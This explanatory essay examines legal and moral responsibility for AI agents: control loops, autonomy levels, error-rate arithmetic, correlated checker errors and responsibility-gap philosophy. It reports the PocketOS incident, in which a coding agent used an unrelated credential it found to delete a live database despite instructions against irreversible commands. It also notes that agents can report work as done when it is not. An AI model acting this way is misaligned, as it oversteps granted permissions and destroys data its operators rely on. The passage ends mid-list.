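# Who is responsible for what an AI agent does as models and control loops improve

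## The parties behind an agent's action and the meanings of responsibility

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model, the kind of program that writes a chatbot's replies, chooses steps towards a goal and carries them out with tools. Businesses use agents to answer customers, process refunds and write software, often with little or no human approval. When an agent does harm, the people affected want to know who has to explain it and who has to pay. The answer may change as the technology improves. If a business gives its agent a stronger model, or installs a version that checks its own work, the business may become responsible for less, for more, or for different things.

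As an agent improves, the business might answer for less, because the agent makes fewer mistakes and the business's staff have less to do with any one of them. It might answer for more, because it chose to let the agent run on its own over many more transactions. Or its staff's errors on single cases might matter less, and its choices about what to delegate might matter more. In 2026 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) put a related question to a working group of more than 20 lawyers, officials, academics and company staff, some from OpenAI, Google and Meta. The resulting discussion paper, *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (IMDA, 2026), treats it as an open question whether accountability changes as agents become more autonomous and less predictable. That is slightly different from asking what changes as agents improve, since a better model need not have more autonomy.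 *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues that people decide how far an agent may act alone.

### Agents and control loops

The programmer Simon Willison writes in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (2025) that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is software that the model can call, such as a program that searches an order database or sends an instruction to a payment service.

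When a customer asks an AI agent for a refund, the model receives the goal, her message and a list of the tools it may use. It writes a request to look up her order. The software around the model, called the control loop or harness, carries out the lookup and adds the result to the text the model works from. The model then writes its next request, and the process repeats until it meets a stopping condition, such as a final answer or a time limit. The model can only request a payment, and the control loop either executes the request or blocks it. This matters for responsibility because different companies often make the model and the control loop.

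Ordinary automated processes and AI agents both run many steps without a person. Anthropic's *Building Effective AI Agents* distinguishes workflows, whose path a programmer fixes in advance, from agents, which choose each step based on the result of the last one. Many products combine the two by letting a model plan freely within access rules it cannot change.

Control loops became much more elaborate in 2026, at least for agents that write software. *Loop Engineering* (Osmani, 2026), a blog post that helped to name the practice, describes a system that starts agents on a schedule, gives them work, has a second agent check the first one's work, and keeps a written record for the next run. Osmani includes the second agent because a model is "way too nice grading its own homework". A research paper with the same main title (Lulla, Nersesyan and colleagues, 2026) adds spending limits, restrictions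 on what an agent may change without approval, and set points at which the loop calls for a person. The researchers searched 36,710 public software projects and found such loops in 217 of them, about 0.6%. They found no systematic evidence of the benefits claimed for loops in the practitioners' writings they reviewed.

"Checks its own work" can mean very different things, too. Macedo (2026), in *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, ranks checks on a five-step ladder:

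1. a fixed test with a definite right answer
2. a rule that the output must satisfy
3. evidence from real use, which is reliable but slow to arrive
4. the opinion of a second model
5. a person's decision

For a refund, software can compare the amount with the price the customer paid, which is a check near the top of the ladder. Deciding whether her story about a broken zip is true takes judgment, and a second model can only offer another opinion. Macedo classified 50 loops from a public catalogue by hand. Seventy percent relied mainly on the first two kinds of check, 22% on a model's opinion, and one loop on a person. Most of the loops were designs that enthusiasts chose to publish, so the figures are a poor guide to what a retailer or a bank runs.

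Osmani likes loops but warns that one running unattended also makes mistakes with nobody watching, and that its report that a job is done does not prove that it is. He is writing about good programming habits, not legal duties, but his point bears on the opening question because a business that adds a software checker has not added anyone who will answer for the checker's verdict.

### Who controls what

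IMDA's working group listed nine kinds of actor involved with an agent and what each can and cannot control. The list was a working document, not the group's settled position. The version below merges some of the technical roles and lists the approver separately from the user.

| Party | Controls | Does not control |
|---|---|---|
| Developer: trains the model | Training data, model design, safety tests, built-in limits | How others adapt and instruct the model |
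| Supplier: builds the model into an agent product | The control loop, standing instructions, choice of tools, safeguards | How far the operator relies on the product, and the quality of the operator's data |
| Tool provider: offers a service the agent can call | The tool's code, access rules and security | When the agent calls the tool, and why |
| Operator: runs the agent for its own purposes | The task, the agent's permissions, monitoring, which actions need approval | Flaws in the product it bought, failures of outside services |
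| Approver: allows or refuses a particular action | The decision on that action | Which actions come up for approval |
| User: gives the agent a request | The wording and context of the request | How the agent works inside |
| Third party: suffers harm without having built or run the agent | Very little, beyond complaining or claiming | Everything above |

EU law calls the operator the deployer, and IMDA uses that word as well.

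One company can hold several of these roles. A developer that sells its own agent to the public is also a supplier, and a bank that builds an agent in-house is both supplier and operator. In a two-person firm, one owner may be operator, user and approver. Control also varies within a role. A developer can cut off a customer who misuses its model if it runs the model on its own servers, but not if it has published the model for download.

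An incident in April 2026 involved nearly all the parties. PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to manage bookings. Its founder, Jer Crane, announced that an agent had deleted the company's live database. Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* is based on his posts, so it mostly lacks the other companies' side. Anthropic developed the model, Claude Opus 4.6. Cursor supplied the coding agent built on it. Railway, a cloud host, provided the storage and the interface for changing it. PocketOS was the operator.

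By Crane's account, the agent was doing a routine job when it encountered a credential mismatch. It searched for another credential, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume that turned out to hold both live data and the backups. This all took nine seconds. Crane says he had created the credential to manage web domains and did not know it could also delete data. Railway's interface did not require confirmation. The agent's standing instructions warned against irreversible commands that nobody had requested, but an instruction alone cannot stop a model from running them. Crane later said that the data had been recovered.

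When Crane asked the agent why, it produced a long apology in which it admitted to guessing. IMDA's group cautions that a model's explanations of its own conduct are generated text and may not match the process that led to the act, so the apology is weak evidence of what went wrong.

The car-rental companies were the third parties. According to LatestLY's *AI Goes Rogue!*, PocketOS staff helped them rebuild their bookings by hand from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. In The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?*, the technology chief of GovTech Singapore, the government's digital agency, says more generally that each party has only partial control.

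### Four senses of "responsible"

People who disagree about who was responsible for the PocketOS deletion may simply be using the word "responsible" differently. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes several meanings of responsibility, following the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. With some rearrangement, its scheme gives four: causing an outcome, deserving blame for it, having to account for it, and being legally liable for it.

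Causing an outcome is the least demanding meaning of responsibility. Porter and colleagues count something as a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that together were enough to produce the outcome. An outcome can have many causes, and software can be one of them. The agent's command and the stored credential were both causes of the deletion. The missing confirmation step probably was too, although an agent might have clicked through one.

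To deserve blame, a person must also have been a cause of what happened, been able to choose otherwise, and been in a position to foresee what would follow. The person must also have failed in a moral duty or in the care that people owe one another. Crane appeals to the foresight condition when he says he did not know what the credential could do. A critic would reply that he should have found out before leaving it within an agent's reach. Like most philosophers, Porter and colleagues start from the assumption that software cannot deserve blame, because it cannot choose to act differently. Some writers infer that certain harms fall into a responsibility gap, where no person can fairly answer for them.

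Accountability is the duty to explain an outcome, put it right and accept the consequences. It usually comes with a position, and someone can be accountable without having done anything wrong. PocketOS had to answer to its customers regardless of what Cursor or Railway had done. Porter and colleagues instead use "accountability" to mean deserving blame, and call the duties of a position "role-responsibility". They hold that an agent can have tasks but no duties. Willison similarly thinks accountability is the one thing that still sets human staff apart from agents, and he finds it absurd to put an agent on a performance improvement plan.

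Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty, and its conditions depend on the branch of law. Negligence, the main route to compensation for carelessness in English law and the systems descended from it, requires that the defendant owed the victim a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused harm of a kind the duty covers. Strict liability does not require proof of carelessness. Under vicarious liability, an employer can be liable for a wrong that an employee commits. *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on modelling responsibility for safety-critical AI, points out that a party can be liable in this way without having contributed to causing the harm. Porter and colleagues list causation as a requirement of liability, which is consistent with this point if only the employee has to have caused the harm.

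The four meanings of responsibility can each apply to a different party, as in this example without AI. A packer at a medicines wholesaler skips a check and puts the wrong label on a sealed box. A pharmacy assistant hands the box to a customer, who falls ill. The assistant helped to cause the illness but could not have known the label was wrong, so the blame belongs to the packer. The pharmacist in charge has to explain to the customer what happened and make sure she gets the right tablets. As the packer's employer, the wholesaler is liable to compensate her, even if its directors did nothing wrong.

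Much confusion about agents comes from mixing up these senses. "The agent did it" may be accurate as a statement about causes, but it doesn't answer the other three questions. In *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, tells businesses that they are responsible for an agent's acts in the same way as for an employee's, even if another company designed the agent. The guidance is about accountability and liability towards customers, so a business could accept all of it and still think that its supplier deserved the blame.

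### An invented refund agent

This example uses an invented retailer and invented figures. The retailer sells goods online in the UK, and it is the operator because it runs an agent that handles refund requests. It bought the agent from a supplier, which built it on another company's model. A payment company provides the tool that sends the refunds. The customers are the users, and a clerk at the retailer is the approver.

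The agent's job is realistic, and the CMA uses refunds as an example in its guidance. The agent has to respect customers' legal rights when goods are faulty or when they change their minds within the time allowed, as well as any longer returns period the retailer has promised. The CMA tells businesses to look out for faults such as an agent not always taking the longer period into account.

Before the upgrade, the invented agent handles 200 refunds a day, and the clerk approves each one.

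After the upgrade, a stronger model runs inside a loop that checks its own work. The agent now takes 20,000 actions a day, sending 2% of them to the clerk and carrying out the rest without anyone's approval. The developer and the supplier provided the stronger model and the loop, and the retailer decided what share of the actions the clerk would see.

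## What a better model and a more elaborate loop change

The stronger model and more elaborate loop made the hypothetical retailer's agent more sophisticated. The agent also became more autonomous, because the clerk stopped seeing most of its actions. The retailer could have adopted the better technology and still had the clerk check every refund. Following one refund request through four designs, starting with the simplest, helps show who makes which choice.

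### Four designs

| Design | Goal | Steps | Permissions | Stopping point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that only suggests | The clerk chooses it, case by case | The clerk takes them, with suggestions | None to set, since the model cannot act | The clerk decides |
| Tool loop with approval of each action | The operator sets the task and the customer makes the request | The model proposes them and the approver allows or refuses | The operator sets them, within what the product offers | A final answer, a refusal or a limit |
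| Planner, checking model and sub-agents | As above | The planner divides the work and sub-agents fill in the detail | The operator sets them in advance, and the loop enforces them | The checker passes the work, or the loop calls a person |
| Unattended agents in parallel | The operator writes it once, and a schedule or event starts each run | The agents choose them | As above | The loop's own rules, or a person who shuts it down |

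In the simplest design, the model can only write text. Suppose a customer complains that the zip on her coat has broken. A clerk pastes her message into a chat window, and the model drafts a reply and suggests refunding £60. No money moves until the clerk opens the payment screen and enters an amount. The clerk sees the whole case and can check the order before acting. A stronger model would make better suggestions, but it could still only write text.

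Before the upgrade, the retailer's agent is a tool loop with approval. When the model requests a £60 payment, the loop shows the request to the clerk and sends it to the payment company only if the clerk agrees. The clerk sees every payment but learns about it mostly from the facts the agent attaches. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, long worked this way by default. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it asked before running a command or changing a file, and users grew tired of the prompts and stopped reading them closely.

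After the upgrade, a planning model splits the job between sub-agents, agents that each do one narrow part of it. One checks the order, another looks at the customer's photo of the zip, and another works out what the policy allows. The planner combines their answers into a payment request, and a checking model approves it or sends it back. The clerk sees only the 2% of actions that the loop refers to them, and the rest are recorded in a log that may go unread. If the sub-agents return only summaries, neither the planner nor a clerk who reads the planner's account can see what the summaries omit.

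Many commercial products are more constrained than this. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 products, 13 of which are business workflow agents. These typically let a model act within the individual steps of a workflow that someone has laid out.

In the last design, nobody watches while the agents work. Many copies of the refund agent run overnight, each on a different customer's request, and the clerk arrives to a page of totals and a queue of exceptions. Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, already runs research agents overnight, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Its agents hand back finished code changes, which people review in the morning before the code takes effect. Refunds sent overnight, however, have already gone out by the time the clerk arrives.

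There is some evidence on how people and agents divide decisions in software work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions with a person taking part. A model read the transcripts and attributed each decision to the person or the agent. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counted as done, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Each prompt led to about 10 actions on average, and sometimes over 100. A refund agent works with even less human direction, because the retailer writes the instructions once and the agent then handles thousands of requests.

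The model does not grant itself permissions in any of these designs, but an operator can grant more than it realises, as PocketOS did with its stored credential.

### Autonomy as a design decision

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. They argue that developers can hold the model, the tools and the setting fixed and still choose how much autonomy to allow. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult someone before each action, and a weak one can have a lot if its task is simple and narrow. Their five levels describe the user's role:

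1. **Operator.** The user plans and drives the work, and the agent helps when asked. (This "operator" is the person at the keyboard, not the organisation that runs the agent.)
2. **Collaborator.** Both plan and both work, and the user can take over at any time.
3. **Consultant.** The agent plans and does the work, asking the user for advice and preferences. The user can request changes but may have no way to take over.
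4. **Approver.** The agent asks only when it is stuck, needs something like a password, or reaches an action that requires sign-off.
5. **Observer.** The user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

They illustrate the levels with a request for a report on how generative AI has affected the US economy, keeping the agent's model and tools the same at every level. At level 1, the agent suggests search terms while the user does the research. At level 2, the agent does the reading and the user does the data analysis. At level 4, the agent picks its own datasets and interrupts the user only when it needs something like an access key. At level 5, it delivers a finished report.

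On this scale, the upgraded refund agent is at level 4 for the actions it sends to the clerk and close to level 5 for everything else. So a single agent can operate at two levels, and the retailer's settings determine which actions fall under each.

*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), a governance framework for use inside a large company, also treats capability and permission separately, rating each on its own five-level scale. In 2023, Morris and colleagues proposed a scheme that, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), suggests that higher levels of autonomy become achievable as capability grows. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes the same scheme as treating autonomy as a separable choice about deployment. The two readings are compatible, since a better model can make a level of autonomy practical without obliging anyone to use it.

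Level 4 poses a harder problem for Feng and colleagues. The agent must seek approval for consequential actions, but they accept that it may struggle to tell which actions those are. Suppose the retailer requires the agent to send every refund over £100 to the clerk. Ordinary software can enforce that rule, and people have fully determined the agent's autonomy. If the rule is instead "ask when unsure", the model's own judgment determines how many cases the clerk sees. An upgrade could then halve that number without anyone at the retailer changing a setting.

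Their proposed test for autonomy has a similar weakness. The tester first gives the agent no help, then adds help until it succeeds often enough, and the amount it needed determines its level. A better model would need less help and so get a higher level, even if nobody had redesigned anything. Their argument works best for what an agent *may* do, because how much it actually does alone also depends on the model.

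### What people let Claude Code do

Anthropic's autonomy study tests this on real use, with data from two sources. The first is a sample of 998,481 tool calls, or single actions, by agents that customers built on Anthropic's models. The sample covers many businesses, but the researchers could not link the actions into whole runs. The second is Claude Code, where they could follow a session from start to finish.

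Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users who had reached 750 sessions. Interruptions rose too, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among experienced ones. (A turn runs from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.) Anthropic's explanation is that people move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but experienced users may also attempt harder jobs, which need more correction. And since the product asked for manual approval by default, some of the rise in automatic approval may come from people discovering a setting they had wanted from the start.

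The study also found that the median turn lasted around 45 seconds and that this barely changed. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat from mid-January. The growth was smooth across model releases, whereas Anthropic argues that capability alone should have produced a jump with each new model.

This supports Feng and colleagues, though not conclusively, because people may take weeks to discover what a new model can handle, so its effect could appear gradually. There is some evidence from Anthropic's own staff that capability matters. Between August and December, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of times they stepped in fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Anthropic concludes that the model, the user and the product together produce the autonomy seen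 in practice. The model's part includes stopping to ask questions, which Claude Code did more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

The study has limits that matter for a retailer. It covers one company's models over a few months. Claude did much of the classifying, including estimating human involvement, and Anthropic treats those estimates as an upper bound. Nearly half the tool calls were for software engineering, and no more than a few percent were for customer service. Programmers can test code before they release it, so they may be quicker than people in other fields to let an agent act on its own.

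A cleaner example came in August 2026, when Anthropic changed Claude Code's default on several of its plans. New sessions no longer asked the user to approve each action. Instead, a classifier, a model that sorts actions into safe and risky, blocked those that looked destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the loop returned to manual approval. The change gave the same model more autonomy for customers who left the settings alone. Customers could choose a different default, and a quarter of interactive sessions were already starting with permission checks bypassed. "Set by people" can therefore mean that the supplier sets the level of autonomy and the operator accepts it.

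### More actions, fewer errors in each

The invented retailer now has more autonomy and a better agent, and customers will feel the effect of both. Suppose that before the upgrade the agent made a serious error, such as paying the wrong person or refusing a refund the law requires, in 1 of every 1,000 actions. After it, the rate is 1 in 10,000. These rates are invented too. The expected number of serious errors is the number of actions multiplied by the error rate:

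| | Actions a day | Serious error rate | Expected serious errors a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the upgrade | 200 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.2 |
| After the upgrade | 20,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 2 |

The upgraded agent is ten times as reliable per action but takes a hundred times as many actions, so it makes ten times as many serious errors. The retailer used to have one serious error every five days and now has two a day. To keep the total at its old level, the upgraded agent would have to make only one serious error in 100,000 actions.

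Whether customers as a whole are worse off depends on who, if anyone, did the other work before the upgrade. If staff handled the remaining 19,800 cases and also made a serious error in 1 of every 1,000, the retailer already had about 20 serious errors a day, and the upgrade cut them to 2. If the extra actions are new, such as credits that nobody used to offer, the total has risen tenfold. An operator that quotes only the error rate or only the number of errors leaves out relevant information.

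The clerk now reviews two percent of 20,000 cases, or 400 a day, which is twice the old workload. If the loop picked those cases at random, they would include a serious error about once every 25 days, and nearly all the errors would reach customers unreviewed. The arrangement makes sense only if the loop is good at picking the cases likely to be wrong.

Errors that average two a day may also arrive unevenly. The agent might make none for a month, then misread a new promotion and make sixty in a morning. With 200 refunds a day and a clerk reading each one, the clerk would probably have noticed the problem by lunchtime.

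### How reliable agents are now

There is good evidence that newer models make fewer mistakes, but less evidence that they have become dependable. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. One test simulated airline customer service, including refunds and booking changes. The other, GAIA, consisted of open-ended research tasks. The researchers ran each task five times, then reworded the instructions and made the tools fail.

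Over those two years accuracy climbed steadily, but overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability rose moderately in customer service and barely on GAIA. Models that could do a task often failed it on another attempt under the same conditions, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. A retailer's agent could therefore give different answers to two customers with identical complaints.

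The refund results are more encouraging. The newest models broke the rules much less often than older ones, and serious breaches were rare. Incorrect charges and refunds were still the most common kind of breach. In customer service, recent models were also generally better at telling their own successes from their failures. The retailer's loop relies on this to choose its 2% well. On GAIA, this ability did not noticeably improve, and some of the newest models did worse.

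These results cannot confirm an error rate like the invented retailer's. The customer-service test ran each of its 26 usable tasks five times, which gives 130 ordinary runs per model, far too few to tell an error rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 10,000. Rabanser and colleagues used one loop for each test, and a different loop might have done better or worse. The retailer would have to learn the rate from its own records. As a rule of thumb, about 30,000 independently checked actions with no serious error would give 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. The agent takes that many actions in a day and a half, but somebody would have to check each of them.

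Another difficulty is that agents fail more often on longer tasks. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, estimates the task length at which an agent fails half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, the estimate was nearly five hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, about as far as its tasks can reliably measure. This is rapid progress, but an agent still fails half the time on tasks of these lengths, a failure rate no retailer would accept for refunds.

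Small error rates also add up over a run. If each action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious error, and the errors are independent, a run of 100 actions has about a 90% chance of avoiding one. If the error rate falls to 1 in 10,000 but the run grows to 1,000 actions, the chance is still about 90%. These estimates are pessimistic because real loops can catch and repair some of their mistakes, and how pessimistic they are depends on the checks.

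### When the checker makes the same mistake

Suppose the invented retailer's better error rate came entirely from the checking model. The main model still makes a serious error in 1 of every 1,000 actions, or 20 a day. In the supplier's tests, the checker misses one error in ten. At that rate, serious errors would reach customers in 1 of every 10,000 actions, or 2 a day. But this assumes that the checker spots the main model's errors at least as well as it spots errors in general.

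Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, sets out what happens otherwise. Let *b* be the chance that the first model makes an error on a particular case, and *t* the chance that the checker misses an error there. Across all cases, the share of errors that escape is

average of *b* × average of *t* + covariance of *b* and *t*

The covariance is positive when the cases that are hard for the first model are also hard for the checker.

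Suppose 1% of the retailer's requests arrive after the customer's legal right to change her mind has ended but within the retailer's own, longer returns period. The main model gets a tenth of these wrong, because it tends to apply the legal limit, and these are its only serious errors, 20 a day. The checker has the same tendency and misses half of them, so 10 serious errors a day get through instead of 2. Its average miss rate across all requests is still one in ten, because it would miss just under a tenth of any errors on the other 99%.

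The supplier's figure would be accurate but still mislead the retailer. The supplier's testers planted errors across all kinds of request, and the checker caught 90% of them. Ghanem proposes comparing how often a checker misses the first model's own errors with how often it misses errors planted independently. Here the checker misses 50% of the first model's errors and 10% of the planted ones, a ratio of five. Full independence between the checker and the first model would give a ratio of one.

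Real models do tend to get the same questions wrong. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models to choose the better of two answers and measured how often they were wrong together. They made ten judges by running five small, openly available models with two styles of prompt each. Together, the ten provided about as much statistical information as 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were right 91–93% of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as chance would predict. By the same measure, they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges.

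Buying the checker from another company may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlapped more between models from the same developer, but also between more accurate models, whoever made them. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the errors of leading models from different providers overlapped about as much as those of leading models from the same provider. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors even between language models and a different kind of automated judge. Adding five weaker models to a panel of six leading ones roughly doubled the panel's independent information, but on one set of questions the mixed panel's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three best models alone. None of these judges was checking refunds, so the exact figures may differ for that task.

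Redundant checks are still worth having. In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers write the same missile-defence program independently, and found that the programs failed together far more often than chance would predict. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They ran 48 of the resulting programs on a million test cases. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the cases, against about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of these shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Even so, letting three programs vote cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

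A fixed rule can do better than a second model on the errors the rule covers. Ordinary software that compared the purchase date with the retailer's longer returns period would catch every serious error in the invented example, provided someone had entered the period correctly. It could not judge the story about the zip, however. If the retailer's written returns policy is ambiguous, the agent and its checker both work from that ambiguous wording, whichever models the supplier chose.

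## Does machine autonomy leave no one responsible?

Suppose the invented retailer's agent misreads a promotion, its checking model makes the same mistake, and sixty customers wrongly lose their refunds in one morning. The developer didn't foresee the mistake, the supplier's tests looked fine, and the clerk never saw the cases. Some philosophers would say that nobody may be to blame, however long anyone investigates.

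### Matthias's argument

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, made the original case. He was writing about machines that learn while they work, and his reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and could choose between alternatives in the light of them.
2. An ordinary machine's operating manual passes control from maker to operator, because it sets out what the machine will do. The operator answers for a machine that works as described, and the maker for one that doesn't.
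3. A learning machine changes its own rules in use, so neither maker nor operator can predict what it will do in a particular case.
4. A supervisor can't restore control if the machine is too fast to follow, has better information than she does, or exists because no expert is available.
5. For some harms, therefore, nobody had enough knowledge or control, and holding anyone responsible would be unjust.

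One of Matthias's examples is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a business meeting at considerable cost. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own settings since installation. The manufacturer may even be able to prove that waiting times will improve in the long run, but a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. Matthias didn't think giving up such machines was realistic, so he expected the responsibility gap to widen.

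Premise 3 only partly fits today's agents. The developer usually finishes training the model before an operator uses it, and the model does not change between refunds, though some control loops keep notes that affect later runs. But Matthias also argued that people can learn what a trained neural network will do only by testing it, and this still largely holds for language models. He argued that statistics don't settle who is responsible, because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best guarantees nothing about any one lift. This matters for agents because an error rate is often the best knowledge an operator has.

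In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to autonomous weapons. If one of them commits a war crime, the programmer and the commanding officer can both say that they did not choose the target. That leaves the machine, which seems pointless to punish. Museum of Synthetic Voices, an anonymous online text, explains that people can destroy a machine, but punishment presupposes someone who can feel it, reflect on guilt and change. Sparrow thought that fighting a war justly requires someone to be answerable for the deaths in it, a much stronger demand than most people would make about a refund. He therefore concluded that states should prohibit such weapons.

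### Four gaps and many hands

Matthias mostly discussed moral and legal responsibility together. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that his argument is about blame, and that AI can open three other gaps. People may lose the ability to explain their own decisions, like a doctor who relies on a diagnostic system she can't understand. Public bodies may be unable to explain themselves to citizens, because the real discretion has moved from case workers to programmers and data analysts, often at private contractors. And the people who design or run a system may not recognise a duty to prevent harm, or may lack the skill or motivation to fulfil it.

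These gaps can occur separately. The invented retailer might find a manager who deserves blame for the sixty refusals and still be unable to tell any customer why the agent refused her.

A responsibility gap can also arise without a machine that learns. Political theorists call one older source of gaps the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that none of them seems responsible for it. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in the 1990s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* observes that complexity makes the problem worse, because people expect an account of what went wrong and a complex system makes that harder to give. The PocketOS deletion had several causes, and no single company was behind all of them.

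*Uncovering the gap* (Llorca Albareda, 2025) argues that AI's responsibility gap is entirely a matter of two problems, many hands and collective agency. If so, improving the model doesn't by itself widen the gap, but adding more companies to the chain might.

Another view is that responsibility can be shared and still be useless. Giessler (2026) attributes it to the philosopher Luciano Floridi in the seminar slides *AI Agents & Autonomous Action*. On this view, the user intended the goal but not the harm, the operator set up the agent but didn't choose the act, and the developer built the system but not that behaviour. All three are responsible, but each one's responsibility is "too thin to function".

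But blame doesn't have to get thinner when people share it. If two people push a stranger's car into a river, each deserves full blame, not half. Maximilian Kiener takes a similar view of AI, and Museum of Synthetic Voices quotes him as finding "an abundance of responsibility" where others find a gap. The claim that sharing thins responsibility is more convincing when applied to the precautions people take beforehand. A supplier and an operator that each expect the other to catch mistakes may both do too little, however much blame they would deserve afterwards.

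### Deploying an agent is a choice

Somebody at the retailer decided to let the agent refuse refunds without asking, even though nobody decided to refuse those sixty. Critics of Matthias argue that making this kind of decision gives a person enough control to be responsible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci apply this argument to a commander who knowingly sends an unpredictable system on a mission in which it kills civilians, and to a manager who puts a car on the road knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict its behaviour. Johannes Himmelreich also argues that commanders can be responsible for what autonomous weapons do, because they have control over whether the weapons cause harm.

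This reply is an objection to the premise that the operator lacks knowledge and control. It is strongest when she could have expected that kind of harm. If errors are independent and the invented retailer averages two serious ones a day, it has about an 86% chance of at least one on a given day. Matthias is right that this figure doesn't identify the customer who will be harmed, but people don't usually require that knowledge before they blame someone. For example, they blame a driver who speeds past a school even though she doesn't know which child she might hit.

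Matthias could answer that society has no real choice but to use these machines. That is fairly plausible for planetary exploration, one of his examples, but not for refunds, which shops handled for a long time without AI agents.

A more serious difficulty is that nobody deserves blame for deploying an agent unless deploying it was a bad choice. Suppose the retailer tested the agent carefully, and it makes 2 serious errors a day where the staff it replaced made 20. Deploying it was probably right, and it's hard to see why the manager should be blamed for the remaining errors. So a more capable agent weakens this reply, because it makes deployment easier to defend. Running the agent at greater volume strengthens the reply, since the operator soon has a long record of how it fails and can't claim to be surprised.

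### Answering without being to blame

Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a responsibility gap, partly because people hold one another responsible in several ways, not only by blaming. This is an objection to the premise that responsibility always requires knowledge and control. The pharmacist whose assistant handed over the wrong tablets had to explain and put things right, although she had done nothing wrong. The retailer's head of customer service can do the same for the sixty customers. Even Matthias allows for this, since he counts a person as responsible if she ought to be able to explain her intentions and beliefs when asked.

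A duty that comes with a job doesn't depend on how good the agent is, so greater capability doesn't affect this reply in principle. In practice, the duty may be harder to carry out. If a planner and several sub-agents produced a refusal, the head of customer service may have only their summaries to go on. A better model can write a more persuasive explanation without making it more accurate.

Some victims will also want more than an explanation and a payment. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that compensation may not change the behaviour of a company that can easily afford it. They also worry, following John Danaher, that people who can't find a proper target for their anger may look for a scapegoat. In a business, the scapegoat could well be the clerk. She would become what researchers call a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for a system she barely controlled.

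### Gaps people already accept

Bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable care, and people still build them. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, whose argument Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, think AI can be similar. In their view, society should reduce the total risk from a technology and minimise the risk to each person. If it does both, and failures are as rare as the technology allows, it is morally acceptable that some accidents have no culprit. Peter Königs asks when exactly responsibility gaps occur and why they should trouble anyone. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* likewise argues that autonomous systems need not create a gap, and that a gap need not be a problem.

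Simpson and Müller can accept all of Matthias's premises, because they dispute only that the resulting responsibility gap is a threat. Matthias's own examples support their view. He writes that if a technician on Earth loses a remotely steered Mars vehicle in a sandstorm, nobody is responsible and society bears the cost. In The Irish Times (2023), he said that societies had already "sleepwalked" into a much bigger responsibility gap than the one AI creates.

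Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that the comparison with bridges assumes an answer to the hardest question, which is what counts as taking care. Engineers and courts have a reasonable idea of this for bridges but are still working it out for AI. A standard of "as low as technologically feasible" could also leave engineers to decide how much risk other people should accept. These objections seem right, but they concern how Simpson and Müller would set the threshold and don't show that someone must be to blame for every harm.

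More capable agents strengthen the case for accepting responsibility gaps if they reduce the number of people harmed, but they can also widen those gaps. When the retailer's staff made 20 serious errors a day, some of the errors were presumably careless, and a manager could have found out who made them. If the agent makes 2 a day and nobody was careless, customers as a group are much better off, but a larger share of the remaining victims have no one to blame.

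### Designing for human control

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci prefer to prevent gaps by building what they call meaningful human control into the system. The idea came out of the debate about autonomous weapons, and they use a version that Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven published in 2018. It has two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the whole arrangement, including the people in it, responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts.
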